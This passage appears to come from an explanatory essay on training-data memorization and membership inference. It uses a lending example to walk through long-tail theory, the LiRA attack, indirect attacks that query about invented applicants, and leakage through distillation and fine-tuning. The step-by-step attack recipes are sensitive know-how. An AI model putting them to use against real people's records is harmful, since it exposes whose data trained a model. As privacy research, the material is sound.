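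They then retrained on the full CIFAR-100 data without the training images in these pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, a loss of 2.54 points. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of those points. So almost all of the loss came from the test images that the method had linked to the removed training images. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect real dependence and not just noise from the random subsets.

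When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those were images that looked very much alike but came from different series. Among borrowers, the closest equivalent to near-duplicates might be two business partners who apply separately.

Memorization is much more common than influence on strangers. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, but only 1,015 high-influence pairs were found. Most memorized images had no strong effect on any of the 10,000 test images, although a larger test set might have revealed more pairs. The memorized images were still useful as a group. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6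 points for removing the same number at random.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This way, just 38 training images had scores above 0.25. Most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers. A lender who deleted Alice's record and retrained only the last layer would probably leave most of her influence in place.

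### The long-tail theory

Feldman's theory, which his experiments with Zhang were designed to test, explains why an accurate model may have to memorize some of the people it was trained on. Many kinds of data contain a few common subgroups and many rare ones. Statisticians call the rare ones the long tail. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species in different poses and settings, and most combinations are rare.

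The theory assumes that nobody knows in advance how common each subgroup is, and that the model can't predict well for a subgroup until it has trained on an example from that subgroup. It also assumes that everyone in a subgroup has the same correct label, and that a model that fits one member will usually give the others the same label. Feldman argues that the last assumption is natural for nearest-neighbor models and some linear ones, and probably holds for neural networks.

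Now suppose that a subgroup has exactly one record in a dataset of size *n*. It may make up about 1/*n* of the population, in which case more of its members will appear later and memorizing the record will help the model get them right. Or the record may be a freak case that will almost never recur, so memorizing it is useless. A single record gives no way to tell which it is. A model that ignores all one-off records to avoid the freak cases will also get the useful ones wrong, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both. Feldman puts a price on failing to do so:

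expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off records the model gets wrong)

where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the share of the population in a randomly chosen subgroup. In words, τ is the expected share of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in the data.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 records and 50,000 subgroups, in which the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the records are then the only one from their subgroup. With two classes, the best possible model is wrong 8.5% of the time, and a model that guesses at random on the one-off records is wrong about 4 percentage points more often. If every subgroup's share were much larger or much smaller than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records, ignoring one-off records would barely increase the error.

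Loans fit these assumptions less well than photographs do, because one beekeeper's default does not mean that the next will default, whereas every picture of a rare bird shows that bird. In the version of the theory that allows for wrong labels, memorizing a one-off record improves accuracy only if its label is more likely to be correct than any other. If one borrower in ten defaults, a single defaulting beekeeper is weak evidence that most beekeepers will. The most accurate lender would raise Bob's predicted risk somewhat, but would not predict that he will default as Alice did. A credit model therefore needs to memorize less than an image classifier does, although a flexible model may memorize Alice's record anyway.

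### Later theory and evidence

Brown, Bun and colleagues extended the argument beyond labels in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021), which studies when a model has to store other details of its training records. *Datamodels* (2022), a paper on predicting a model's outputs from its training data, summarizes the result: for certain natural distributions, a nearly optimal model must memorize a large part of the data, including parts irrelevant to the task. If loan data followed such a distribution, the lender's model might have to store more about Alice than whether she repaid.

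According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), a model that has memorized two rare examples may be able to predict a combination of them that never appeared in its training data. The paper proves this for a linear model and finds the same effect in experiments with simple networks. Alice's record could therefore affect a wider range of strangers, because Bob might need to share only one unusual trait with her. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a single theory in which a network learns general rules and also memorizes particular facts.

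Experiments have mostly supported the central claim about rare cases. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and its results agreed with Feldman's. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested it by suppressing memorization while training a classifier on a version of ImageNet in which some classes had deliberately few images. The classifier failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. In classes with more images, accuracy sometimes improved and sometimes did not.

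That experiment also limits the theory, because memorization brought no consistent benefit where examples were plentiful. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets, and that memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. I expect the theory to explain more about a model that sorts patients into hundreds of rare diagnoses than about one that predicts repayment for ordinary borrowers.

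### Who is most exposed

A person is most exposed when her record is hard to predict from the rest of the training data. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained an image classifier with standard measures against overfitting and tested which images an attacker could still identify as training data by submitting them to the model. The most recognizable images were mostly outliers within their own class, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a wide sky. This part of the study covered a single image classifier, but the result fits the definition of memorization, which is high when a model could not have predicted a record from the others.

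Alice's record can affect the judgment of Bob only if she is unusual and he resembles her. If nobody like her applies, the model may memorize her record completely without changing its judgment of any real applicant, though an attacker could still invent an applicant who resembles her. The people most exposed through judgments of strangers are therefore rare enough to have few similar records in the training data, but common enough for someone similar to apply later.

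Suppose one applicant in 10,000 keeps bees. A training set of 10,000 borrowers then has about a 37% chance of containing exactly one beekeeper. If it does, the model may judge later beekeepers largely by that one record, and the lender can expect about five of them among its next 50,000 applicants. The chance is the same for every other group of this size. If the applicant pool contains hundreds of such groups, many people in the training set will be in Alice's position, even with a model that is accurate on average.

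The usual protections hurt these groups the most. Differential privacy limits how much a model can memorize. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) explains that atypical examples are especially sensitive to this limit because a model can recognize them only by memorizing them.

Feldman illustrates the loss of accuracy with two groups in a ten-class problem. One has 50,000 training records and the other 10,000, and each contains 5,000 subgroups. Limiting memorization to a score of 0.5 raises the error by about 1.5 points in the larger group and 3.5 points in the smaller one. This limit reduces accuracy as much as protecting the labels with differential privacy at ε ≈ 1.8. Feldman suggests that developers could set a looser privacy limit for the smaller group if the gain in accuracy justifies the risk. Bob would then get a more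 accurate score, but Alice's record would have less protection.

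## How membership inference works and how far to trust it

To find out whether Alice's record was used to train the lender's model, a tester can submit the record to the model and examine the score. The tester needs the full record, including whether Alice repaid, and some idea of what score to expect if the record was used in training and if it wasn't.

*The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting* (Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha, 2017) describes the test as a game. A referee draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, he picks a record from the training set, and if it lands tails, he picks one from the population. The tester sees the record, can query the model, knows what the population looks like and has to guess how the coin landed. Because the training set was drawn from the same population, the record alone doesn't help her, and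 she can do better than 50% only by using the model.

The attacker's true positive rate is the share of members of the training set she flags, and her false positive rate is the share of non-members she flags. Yeom and colleagues call the difference her advantage. An attacker who flags people at random flags both groups at the same rate, so her advantage is zero.

### Pooled DNA and shadow models

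Lecture slides from Northeastern University trace membership inference to genetics. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues studied mixtures of many people's DNA for which only the overall frequency of each genetic variant was known. To test whether a person's DNA was in a mixture, they checked whether his variants were closer to the mixture's frequencies or to those of a similar reference population. One person's DNA shifts the frequency at each position only slightly, but the shifts add up over many thousands of positions. If everyone in the mixture had the same disease, learning that a person was in it could reveal that he had the disease too. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such summary statistics from its public websites.

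Shokri and colleagues describe their problem as essentially the same, except that they query a model instead of using published frequencies. To learn how a model's answers differ between members and strangers, they invented shadow models, which the tester trains on similar data so that she knows which records went into each one. They labeled the shadow models' answers "in" or "out" and trained another model to tell the two apart.

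This method produced the guesses about shoppers and hospital patients. Even when the tester had no real data and generated records by querying the target model, 90% of the guesses about Google's shopping models were right.

### The likelihood ratio attack

The simplest test applies one cutoff to everyone. In the version by Yeom and colleagues, the tester guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below the cutoff, since training lowers the loss on the records it uses. But some people are easy to predict even if the model never trained on their records. An office worker who repaid his loan has a low loss either way, while Alice the defaulting beekeeper may have a higher loss than his even if the model trained on her record.

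Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, designed a test that judges each record by its own standard, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA. For Alice it works as follows:

1. The tester collects records similar to the lender's and trains many shadow models on random samples of them. Half of the models get Alice's record and half do not.
2. She submits Alice's record to each shadow model and notes the probability *p* it gives to what really happened, in this case a default. She converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because values on this scale roughly follow a bell curve.
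3. She fits one bell curve to the values from models with Alice's record and another to the values from models without it.
4. She submits Alice's record to the lender's model, converts the answer in the same way and divides its likelihood under the "with" curve by its likelihood under the "without" curve.

In symbols, the result is

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance.

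Suppose the shadow models trained without Alice's record typically give her a 12% probability of default, and those trained with it give 38%. On the converted scale, the two curves have means of −2 and −0.5, and suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The lender's model returns 35%, or −0.62, which is near the middle of the "with" curve and almost three standard deviations above the middle of the "without" curve. Λ is therefore about 44, meaning this output is about 44 times as likely if Alice was in the training data as if she wasn't. For the office worker, the two curves nearly coincide, so Λ is close to 1 and the tester learns almost nothing.

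By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate identifies more members than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it assumes bell curves and uses a single number from the model, so a better test may exist.

Carlini and colleagues usually trained 256 shadow models and, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiment, used the same models for every record. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the target's record and measures how unusual the observed answer would be for them. In the example, about 0.3% of such models would give Alice's default a probability as high as the lender's model did. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version caught at most a fifth fewer members than the full one.

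### Why average accuracy misleads

Most early papers reported average accuracy, meaning how often the tester guessed right on an equal mix of members and strangers. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show that this average can hide leaks about a few people. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but B is useless, while A exposes one person in a thousand.

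The loss cutoff has this problem in practice. Against a network trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was right about membership 60% of the time. Yet only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, though members should have been most common there. The cutoff could confidently identify only non-members, which made up all of the 1% of images with the highest loss.

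Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. They compared several attacks this way, using 256 shadow models for each attack that needs them.

| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
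| One loss cutoff for everyone | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' method | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| A method that flags only outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The outlier method is the least accurate on average because it makes no confident guess about most records, but it identifies far more members than the loss cutoff.

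If training is ε-differentially private, the test's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. At ε = 1, a tester who wrongly flags 0.1% of strangers can catch at most 0.27% of members. At the same false positive rate, LiRA caught 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 84, so that training can't have been ε-differentially private for any ε below about 4.4.

### How many of the flagged people are members

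A low false positive rate does not by itself make a positive result reliable. That also depends on the base rate, the share of candidates who really are members. Precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Suppose an attack with a true positive rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 0.1% is run on 10,000 candidates. If half are members, it flags 50 of the 5,000 members and 5 of the 5,000 strangers, so about 91% of the people it flags are members. If one in a hundred is a member, it flags 1 of the 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 strangers, so about 9% of the people it flags are members.

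The same applies to Alice. A Λ of 44 raises a tester's probability from 50% to 98%, but from 1% to only 31%. If the lender has 10,000 past borrowers in a region of a million adults, 1% is a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing else. A tester who knows that Alice borrowed from one of three local lenders starts much higher, and the same Λ would make him nearly certain.

### Doubts about the practical threat

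*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) reviews 13 influential attacks across 61 pairings of attack and dataset. It checks whether each attack works on a model that is accurate enough for real use and not badly overfitted, meaning that its training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by at most 10 points. The attack must also reach at least 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member, and take less computation than training the target model.

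Ten of the 37 pairings with enough information met the overfitting condition, 12 of 50 met the accuracy condition, and 16 of 61 met the precision condition. Eight of the 13 attacks needed too much computation. None met all four conditions, and the review concludes that membership inference is a weak threat to predictive models and does not justify the accuracy lost by using differential privacy.

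One attack from 2022, on records of bank customers, resembles the lender's case. Its precision was 90% when half the candidates were members, but by the formula above it would fall to 50% if only one in ten were. The attacked model was also badly overfitted, with an accuracy of 92% on training members and 75% on strangers.

Having to train shadow models is less of an obstacle to attacking a lender's model than a large model. Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train one CIFAR network, and a logistic regression on 10,000 rows takes seconds, so an attacker can easily train hundreds of shadow models. Getting similar records and Alice's own record is harder. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that membership inference would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information about the person.

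Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested LiRA under harder conditions. They attacked models trained with standard measures against overfitting, and their image models started from a network already trained on a large public collection. They set the cutoff using only shadow models, whereas earlier evaluations used the target model's scores on known members, which an outsider would not have. The precision columns below use a stricter cutoff than the column before them, aimed at 0.001% false positives.

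| Model under attack | Accuracy on strangers | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Precision, half are members | Precision, 1 in 10 | Precision, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original training | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, also pretrained | 97.0% | 0.5% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
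| Shopping style, original training | 94.9% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 89.9% |
| Shopping style, against overfitting | 93.2% | 0.8% | 96.6% | 81.1% | 57.7% |

There is strong evidence that good training protects most people, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the better-trained shopping model, the stricter cutoff identified about 19 of nearly 99,000 customers. If one in a hundred of the people tested had been in the training data, roughly four in ten of those flagged would be people the model was not trained on.

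The same experiments weaken one condition in the review. The original CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy gap of only 6 points, so it would count as "not overfitted", yet its loss on images outside the training set was 71 times its loss on those inside it. The accuracy gap doesn't capture this difference because a model can label both groups correctly and still be much more confident about the examples it trained on.

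Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the whole attack 12 times with different random seeds. At the strict cutoff, it flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. They conclude that a single run can't reliably pick out the vulnerable records. Rankings of the records from most to least exposed were more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected if exposure is partly luck. Each run trained 256 models, and any given image was in the training data for half of them. If the attack can catch an image in one out of 200 models trained on it, that image would make the list in about half of the runs. This is a real problem for an auditor who wants a fixed list of people to protect. It also means that Alice may be exposed in this year's model and safe in next year's, even if the lender trains both on the same data.

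### Near-duplicate records

LiRA also assumes that the training data for its "without" models contains nothing like Alice's record. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this is false by training models on all four combinations of with and without the exact record and with and without near-copies of it.

The largest errors came from news articles, which other sites often republish with small edits. LiRA's cutoff was set for 1% false positives. When a language model had trained on an edited copy but not on the article itself, LiRA still flagged the article 99.7% of the time. The overall false positive rate is then

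(1 − d) × a + d × b

where *d* is the share of non-members with a near-copy in the data, *a* is the rate for those without one and *b* the rate for those with one. If only 5% of absent articles had a copy in the training data, the false positive rate would be 5.9% instead of 1%.

In an image classifier, near-copies also made the exact record harder to detect. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test, LiRA scored 0.55 on the vulnerable images without copies, and 0.11 once the training data included eight altered copies of each. The classifier had already learned from the copies what it would have learned from the original. Copies with a conflicting label raised the score by 0.24. By analogy, Alice's default might stand out more if the other beekeepers in the data had repaid.

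Who is harmed depends on whose record the near-copy is. If the copies are Alice's earlier loans, a tester who mistakes them for her latest loan is still right that she was a customer. If the copy belongs to her business partner, the tester may wrongly conclude that Alice was a customer. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers report only that the model was trained on the record or something very like it, unless they can rule out near-copies. This caution matters when a test is used as evidence in a dispute.

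### The people whom averages hide

Critics of membership inference mostly show that it fails against most people, and their opponents reply that averages can hide the exposure of a few. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes a hypothetical "defense" that publishes one training member's record. This defense passes the usual evaluations because one victim among tens of thousands hardly changes the true positive rate. Adding many easily protected records to the data would also improve the measured privacy without helping the people at risk.

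The paper then sets a separate cutoff for each record and measures how often the attack catches that record over many training runs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack caught 4% of members on average and the most vulnerable member 99.9% of the time. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a similar finding by Knolle and colleagues, who could tell almost perfectly whether certain patients were in a medical model's training data. It adds that patients can be harmed without an attacker, because a model may partly recognize a returning patient and therefore misdiagnose her if her health has changed since she contributed her data.

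These estimates have biases too. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that testers usually draw every shadow model's training data from one fixed pool. If each model gets half of the pool, the training sets overlap heavily and the scores vary less than they would with fresh data. This makes the two bell curves look too narrow and too easy to tell apart, by a factor of up to 1.41.

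The bias is too small to explain the extreme cases. If both curves are equally wide, a measured true positive rate of 99.9% at a 0.1% false positive rate would still be about 90% after the full correction. Jälkö and colleagues also show that using a single cutoff for everyone gives different people different false positive rates. When the reported rate is 0.1%, the actual rate may therefore be much higher for some strangers.

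*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how a model owner accused of training on a record could respond by producing an equivalent model trained without it. Against the strongest attacks, this worked for 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, but the method failed for the other 4.3%. The critics of membership inference are right about most borrowers, but a lender with 10,000 borrowers can't conclude from this that the few unusual ones are safe.

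### When a test finds nothing

When a membership inference test finds no leak, a stronger test may still find one. On CIFAR-10, at a 0.1% false positive rate, the loss cutoff identified 0.0% of members and LiRA identified 8.4%, though the leak was the same. Carlini and colleagues warn that training methods that looked private against older attacks may fail against newer ones.

The same caution applies to comparisons of defenses. Khalil and colleagues found on shopping data that penalizing large weights cut the tester's advantage from 13.9% to 4.9% and slightly improved the model's accuracy on strangers. Differential privacy at ε = 2.38 cut the advantage to 0.7%, but accuracy fell from 87.5% to 61.2%. The weight penalty looks like the better tradeoff, but the attacks behind these figures used one cutoff for everyone, and that kind of test is the most likely to miss a few exposed people.

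*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) notes that LiRA's success keeps rising as the tester trains more shadow models, so even LiRA can fail if the tester trains too few. The paper offers developers a check that takes less compute and uses only the model's losses on members and on strangers. For image classifiers, its estimates of LiRA's true positive rate had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. These estimates are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but they are again averages and can't show whether Alice in particular is exposed.

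The number of people tested also matters. Suppose the lender tests 1,000 of its 10,000 borrowers at random and the attack catches none of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, the attack could still catch up to 0.3% of all the borrowers, or 30 people.

A test that only queries the model also doesn't cover attackers who have the model file. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) warns that simple, transparent models such as logistic regression can be the most exposed. An attacker who has the parameters and knows every training row but one can sometimes calculate the missing row with a formula.

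As an extreme case, Yeom and colleagues designed a training procedure to secretly help an attacker. The resulting networks lost only 1 to 5% of their accuracy and did not overfit unusually, but an attacker who knew how to query them could tell exactly who was in the training data. An honest lender has no reason to train a model this way, but the result shows that normal-looking scores don't prove a model is private. All the tests described here depend on submitting Alice's own record.

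## Detecting training members from answers about other people

Alice's record may slightly shift the model's scores for many strangers. A tester who collects enough of those scores could work out that she was in the training data without submitting her record. Two research teams have tried this. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, let the tester make up the strangers' records. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, gave the tester only answers that someone else had requested.

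### Unique influence

Long and colleagues asked whether a tester can detect any training members of a model that doesn't overfit. They trained networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (from census data), whether cells from a breast lump are malignant, and which digit a handwritten image shows. In the models they attacked successfully, accuracy on training members and on strangers differed by less than one percentage point.

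They trace the leaks to a record's "unique influence", which it has if the answers to some set of queries reliably reveal that the model trained on it. The size of the effect matters less than whether another record could have caused it. Suppose Alice's default raises the predicted risk of every beekeeper. If the lender may also have lent to some other beekeeper who defaulted, an observer can't tell from the raised scores which of the two was in the data.

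To find such records, the team trained reference models, also called shadow models, and compared their responses to each record. Two records count as neighbors if the models respond to them in nearly the same way. The team kept only records expected to have fewer than 0.1 neighbors in the training data. This left 13 of 20,000 people in the census data, 5 of 200 in the cancer data and 16 of 20,000 digits.

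They then submitted these records to 100 models, half of which had trained on each record. They flagged a record if a model that hadn't trained on it would fit it that well less than 1% of the time. This test caught the digits in 74% of the models that had trained on them, and 93% of its flags were right. It caught the census records in only 5% of cases, with 74% of flags right, and the cancer records in 3%, with 89% right. So the test missed most of the people in most models, even though they had been chosen for being unusual.

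### Asking about invented people

The indirect test leaves out the target's own record. For Alice it would work like this:

1. The tester generates 5,000 random applicants and keeps 50 whose scores tend to move independently of one another.
2. She takes reference models trained without Alice's record and trains each one a little further with the record included. This gives her pairs of models, with and without Alice.
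3. For each invented applicant *q*, she computes the share of pairs in which adding Alice's record raised the predicted probability of Alice's outcome.
4. She keeps the applicants for whom this share is close to 1. If she finds too few, she adjusts their details step by step until Alice's record affects them more consistently.
5. She submits the remaining applicants to the lender's model and checks whether their scores are higher than models without Alice would give. She then combines the results, allowing for scores that move together.

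Several weak clues can combine into strong evidence. If each of ten independent answers is 1.5 times as likely when Alice is in the training data as when she is not, all ten together are about 58 times as likely. Answers about similar people mostly give the same information, so asking about ten nearly identical beekeepers tells the tester little more than asking about one.

Long and colleagues tried this on one target record from each dataset. The table shows how many of the 50 models trained on the record they flagged, and how many of the 50 trained without it they flagged by mistake.

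| Target record | Cutoff | Own record submitted: right / wrong flags | Only invented records submitted: right / wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1% | 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Census | 10% | 17 / 7 | 12 / 4 |
| Cancer | 1% | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Cancer | 10% | 26 / 13 | 8 / 1 |
| Digit | 1% | 50 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Digit | 10% | 50 / 6 | 11 / 10 |

The census result at the strict cutoff stands out because submitting invented people revealed that a record was in the training data, while submitting the record itself did not. If those seven flags had fallen at random among the 100 models, all seven would have landed on models trained with the record only about 0.6% of the time. But this is one record, and the team ran several such comparisons. At the looser cutoff, submitting the record itself caught more models than submitting invented people did in all three datasets.

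The test shows that a model's answers about other people can reveal that someone was in its training data, even when the model has only two classes and almost no overfitting. It is weaker evidence about Bob's case, because he is a real applicant and nobody designed his application to expose Alice. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that their search for useful queries is inefficient and often finds none.

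### A parrot and ten other pictures

Jagielski and colleagues studied distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. For example, the lender could train a teacher on Alice and its other borrowers, have it score people who never borrowed there, and train a student on those scores. The student is never trained on Alice's record, so some developers have used distillation to protect training data.

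The main experiment used the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs. The team removed 5,275 near-duplicates, then set aside 30,000 photographs for teachers and 14,725 for students. In the strictest test, the attacker sees only the teacher's ten probabilities for each student photograph. He has a copy of the private photograph he is looking for but never sees the teacher's probabilities for it.

The attacker trains 4,000 shadow teachers, some with the private photograph and some without. For each student photograph, he fits the same two bell curves as in the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), then multiplies the resulting ratios. This simple version did no better than chance, but two changes made it work.

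- **Which probability to read.** The attacker looks at the probability of the private photograph's label, whatever the student photograph shows. To find a parrot labeled "bird", he checks how bird-like the teacher considers each picture, including pictures of trucks.
- **Which pictures to use.** He keeps only the student photographs whose two curves are furthest apart, ten in the main test. Most of the 14,725 say nothing about the parrot and only add noise.

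An attacker trying to tell whether the teacher had trained on a particular photograph of a red parrot was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten pictures most useful to the attacker showed birds. The others showed things of a similar red, which the teacher rated as slightly more bird-like if it had trained on the parrot. For a yellow car and a yellow truck, the attacker was right 78% and 74% of the time, and most of the useful pictures came from the same class as the target.

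By a rough calculation, a guess based on just one of the ten answers about the parrot would be right only about 58% of the time, assuming the answers are independent and equally informative and the bell curves are equally wide. An observer would typically learn even less from a single answer about Bob, because the team singled out the parrot as an example of a vulnerable photograph.

Across all the photographs, the attack found 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. If half the candidates are members, that is ten correct flags for each wrong one, but the ratio is far lower if members are rare.

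Jagielski and colleagues also ran the attack on hospital and shopping records, with 20,000 records for teachers and 20,000 for students. The answers here are about other people, so this is the closest published test of whether a model's judgment of one person can reveal that another was in its training data. Many records, especially among the hospital records, remained nearly as detectable as when the tester submitted them to the teacher directly. They describe removing near-duplicates only from the photographs, so some of the leakage between patients may come from near-identical records.

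### What the student reveals

A student learns about the private data only through the teacher's answers, so anything it reveals about Alice must have been in those answers about other people. An attack on the student therefore also measures how much information about Alice the answers contain, even if the attacker submits her record to the student.

Such attacks worked surprisingly well. The attacker trained shadow teachers, distilled each one into a shadow student and used the students to run LiRA. The attacks were less accurate on average than attacks on the teacher, but 5% of the photographs lost less than 8 percentage points of detectability. For 5% of the shopping records the loss was less than 5 points, and for 5% of the hospital records it was less than 4.

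The attack on students also outperformed the attack that used the answers directly, although a student can't contain more information than the answers it trained on. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student fills in the gaps between the answers, which makes the information easier to extract. The 0.1% figure therefore understates how much information the answers contain, and a better attack on the answers alone may exist.

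This matters for a lender that sells access to its scores. A customer can distill the lender's model by submitting thousands of applicants other than Alice and training his own copy on the scores. He can then test Alice's record on the copy, and the lender's logs will contain no query about her.

### Why a few records stay exposed

Records that were easy to detect in the teacher were usually easy to detect in the student too. These records tend to be outliers, which affect the teacher's answers about other records only when those records are similar to them. The parrot was detectable because the student set happened to contain red objects that the teacher could misclassify as birds.

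This may explain why distillation gave some records real protection and others almost none, even though they had been equally exposed in the teacher. Random error accounts for part of the variation, but each estimate was accurate to about 1.5 points and the differences were larger than that.

### What makes answers leak more

When the team put near-duplicates back into the photographs, the attack became much better at detecting teacher images that had a close copy in the student set. Removing the near-duplicates also improved the student's accuracy slightly, from about 87.5% to 88%. The lender might create a similar overlap by scoring Alice's business partner, or Alice herself a year later.

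Uncertain answers leaked more than confident ones. The team had CIFAR-10 teachers label photographs from CIFAR-100, which has no classes in common with CIFAR-10. The attack on students improved even though the pictures were unfamiliar to the teachers, while student accuracy fell from about 88% to 85%. The teachers spread their probabilities over more classes, which left more room for traces of particular photographs from the teachers' training data. When the team chose the students' training photographs by how uncertain the teacher was, leakage rose steadily with uncertainty.

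By analogy, a lender's model trained on salaried employees might leak more about those employees when it scores freelancers. The analogy is loose because the image models gave ten numbers per answer and the lender's model gives one.

Developers can also flatten or sharpen the teacher's probabilities before the student sees them by adjusting a setting called temperature. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members caught to about a quarter, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with similar accuracy. But an attacker who sees the flattened answers directly can undo the flattening. An attacker can also make a record easier to detect, both in the teacher and in its answers about other things, by adding mislabeled copies of that record to the teacher's data.

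### How practical the attack is

Jagielski and colleagues call the attack that uses only the teacher's answers "generally impractical" and offer it mainly to explain why distillation leaks. The attack needs thousands of shadow models to work well. The attacker must also have the target record, similar data and the full list of records the teacher scored.

As with LiRA, computation is a smaller obstacle than data for an attacker on a lender's model. The hospital and shopping networks took less than a minute each to train, and the attack began to beat guessing with 100 shadow models, which took about two hours on one graphics processor. But the attacker now needs the applications of thousands of strangers as well as Alice's record. A business partner that supplied those applications would already have one of the two.

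### Distilled language models

*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a later study of language models, provides less direct evidence. It found that none of the distillation techniques it tested protected the teacher's private training data. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. On students, the AUC averaged 69% of its value on the teacher for one model family and 71% for another. Since an AUC can't exceed 1 and guessing gives 0.5, the attacks on those students were moderately successful at best. Smaller students usually leaked less but were also worse at their tasks. At least one technique trained the student directly on the private data, so not all of the leakage passed through the teacher's answers.

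*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student model can reveal private records that only its teacher read. The paper studies a newer method in which the student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, while the teacher may have private records in its input. Tests of how well the student fitted a fixed reference answer often found no trace of these records. The team found traces when they had the student write new text and compared its word probabilities with the highest given by reference models trained without the candidate records.

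### Models adapted to a new task

Few organizations train large models from scratch. Most take a model that someone else has trained on a large dataset (pretrained) and fine-tune it on their own data. A lender might fine-tune a model that a data company pretrained on millions of consumers. The question is then whether the lender's scores reveal which consumers were in the pretraining data.

In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) used an attack called Transfer Membership Inference to detect whether a record was in a model's pretraining data. The attacker can query only the fine-tuned model, which may no longer have a label for that record. In one example, the record was a picture of a dugong, a sea mammal. The fine-tuned model had no "dugong" class, but it was more confident that the picture showed an elephant or a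 platypus if it had been in the pretraining data. The model's confidence in "scissors" hardly changed.

The attacker therefore uses the whole list of probabilities. He pretrains and fine-tunes 128 shadow models, about half with the target image, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The table shows the share of pretraining members detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Pretraining data | New task | Part of the model retrained | Caught through the fine-tuned model | Caught by querying the pretrained model |
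|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 101 kinds of object | Last layer | 20.7% | 37.2% |
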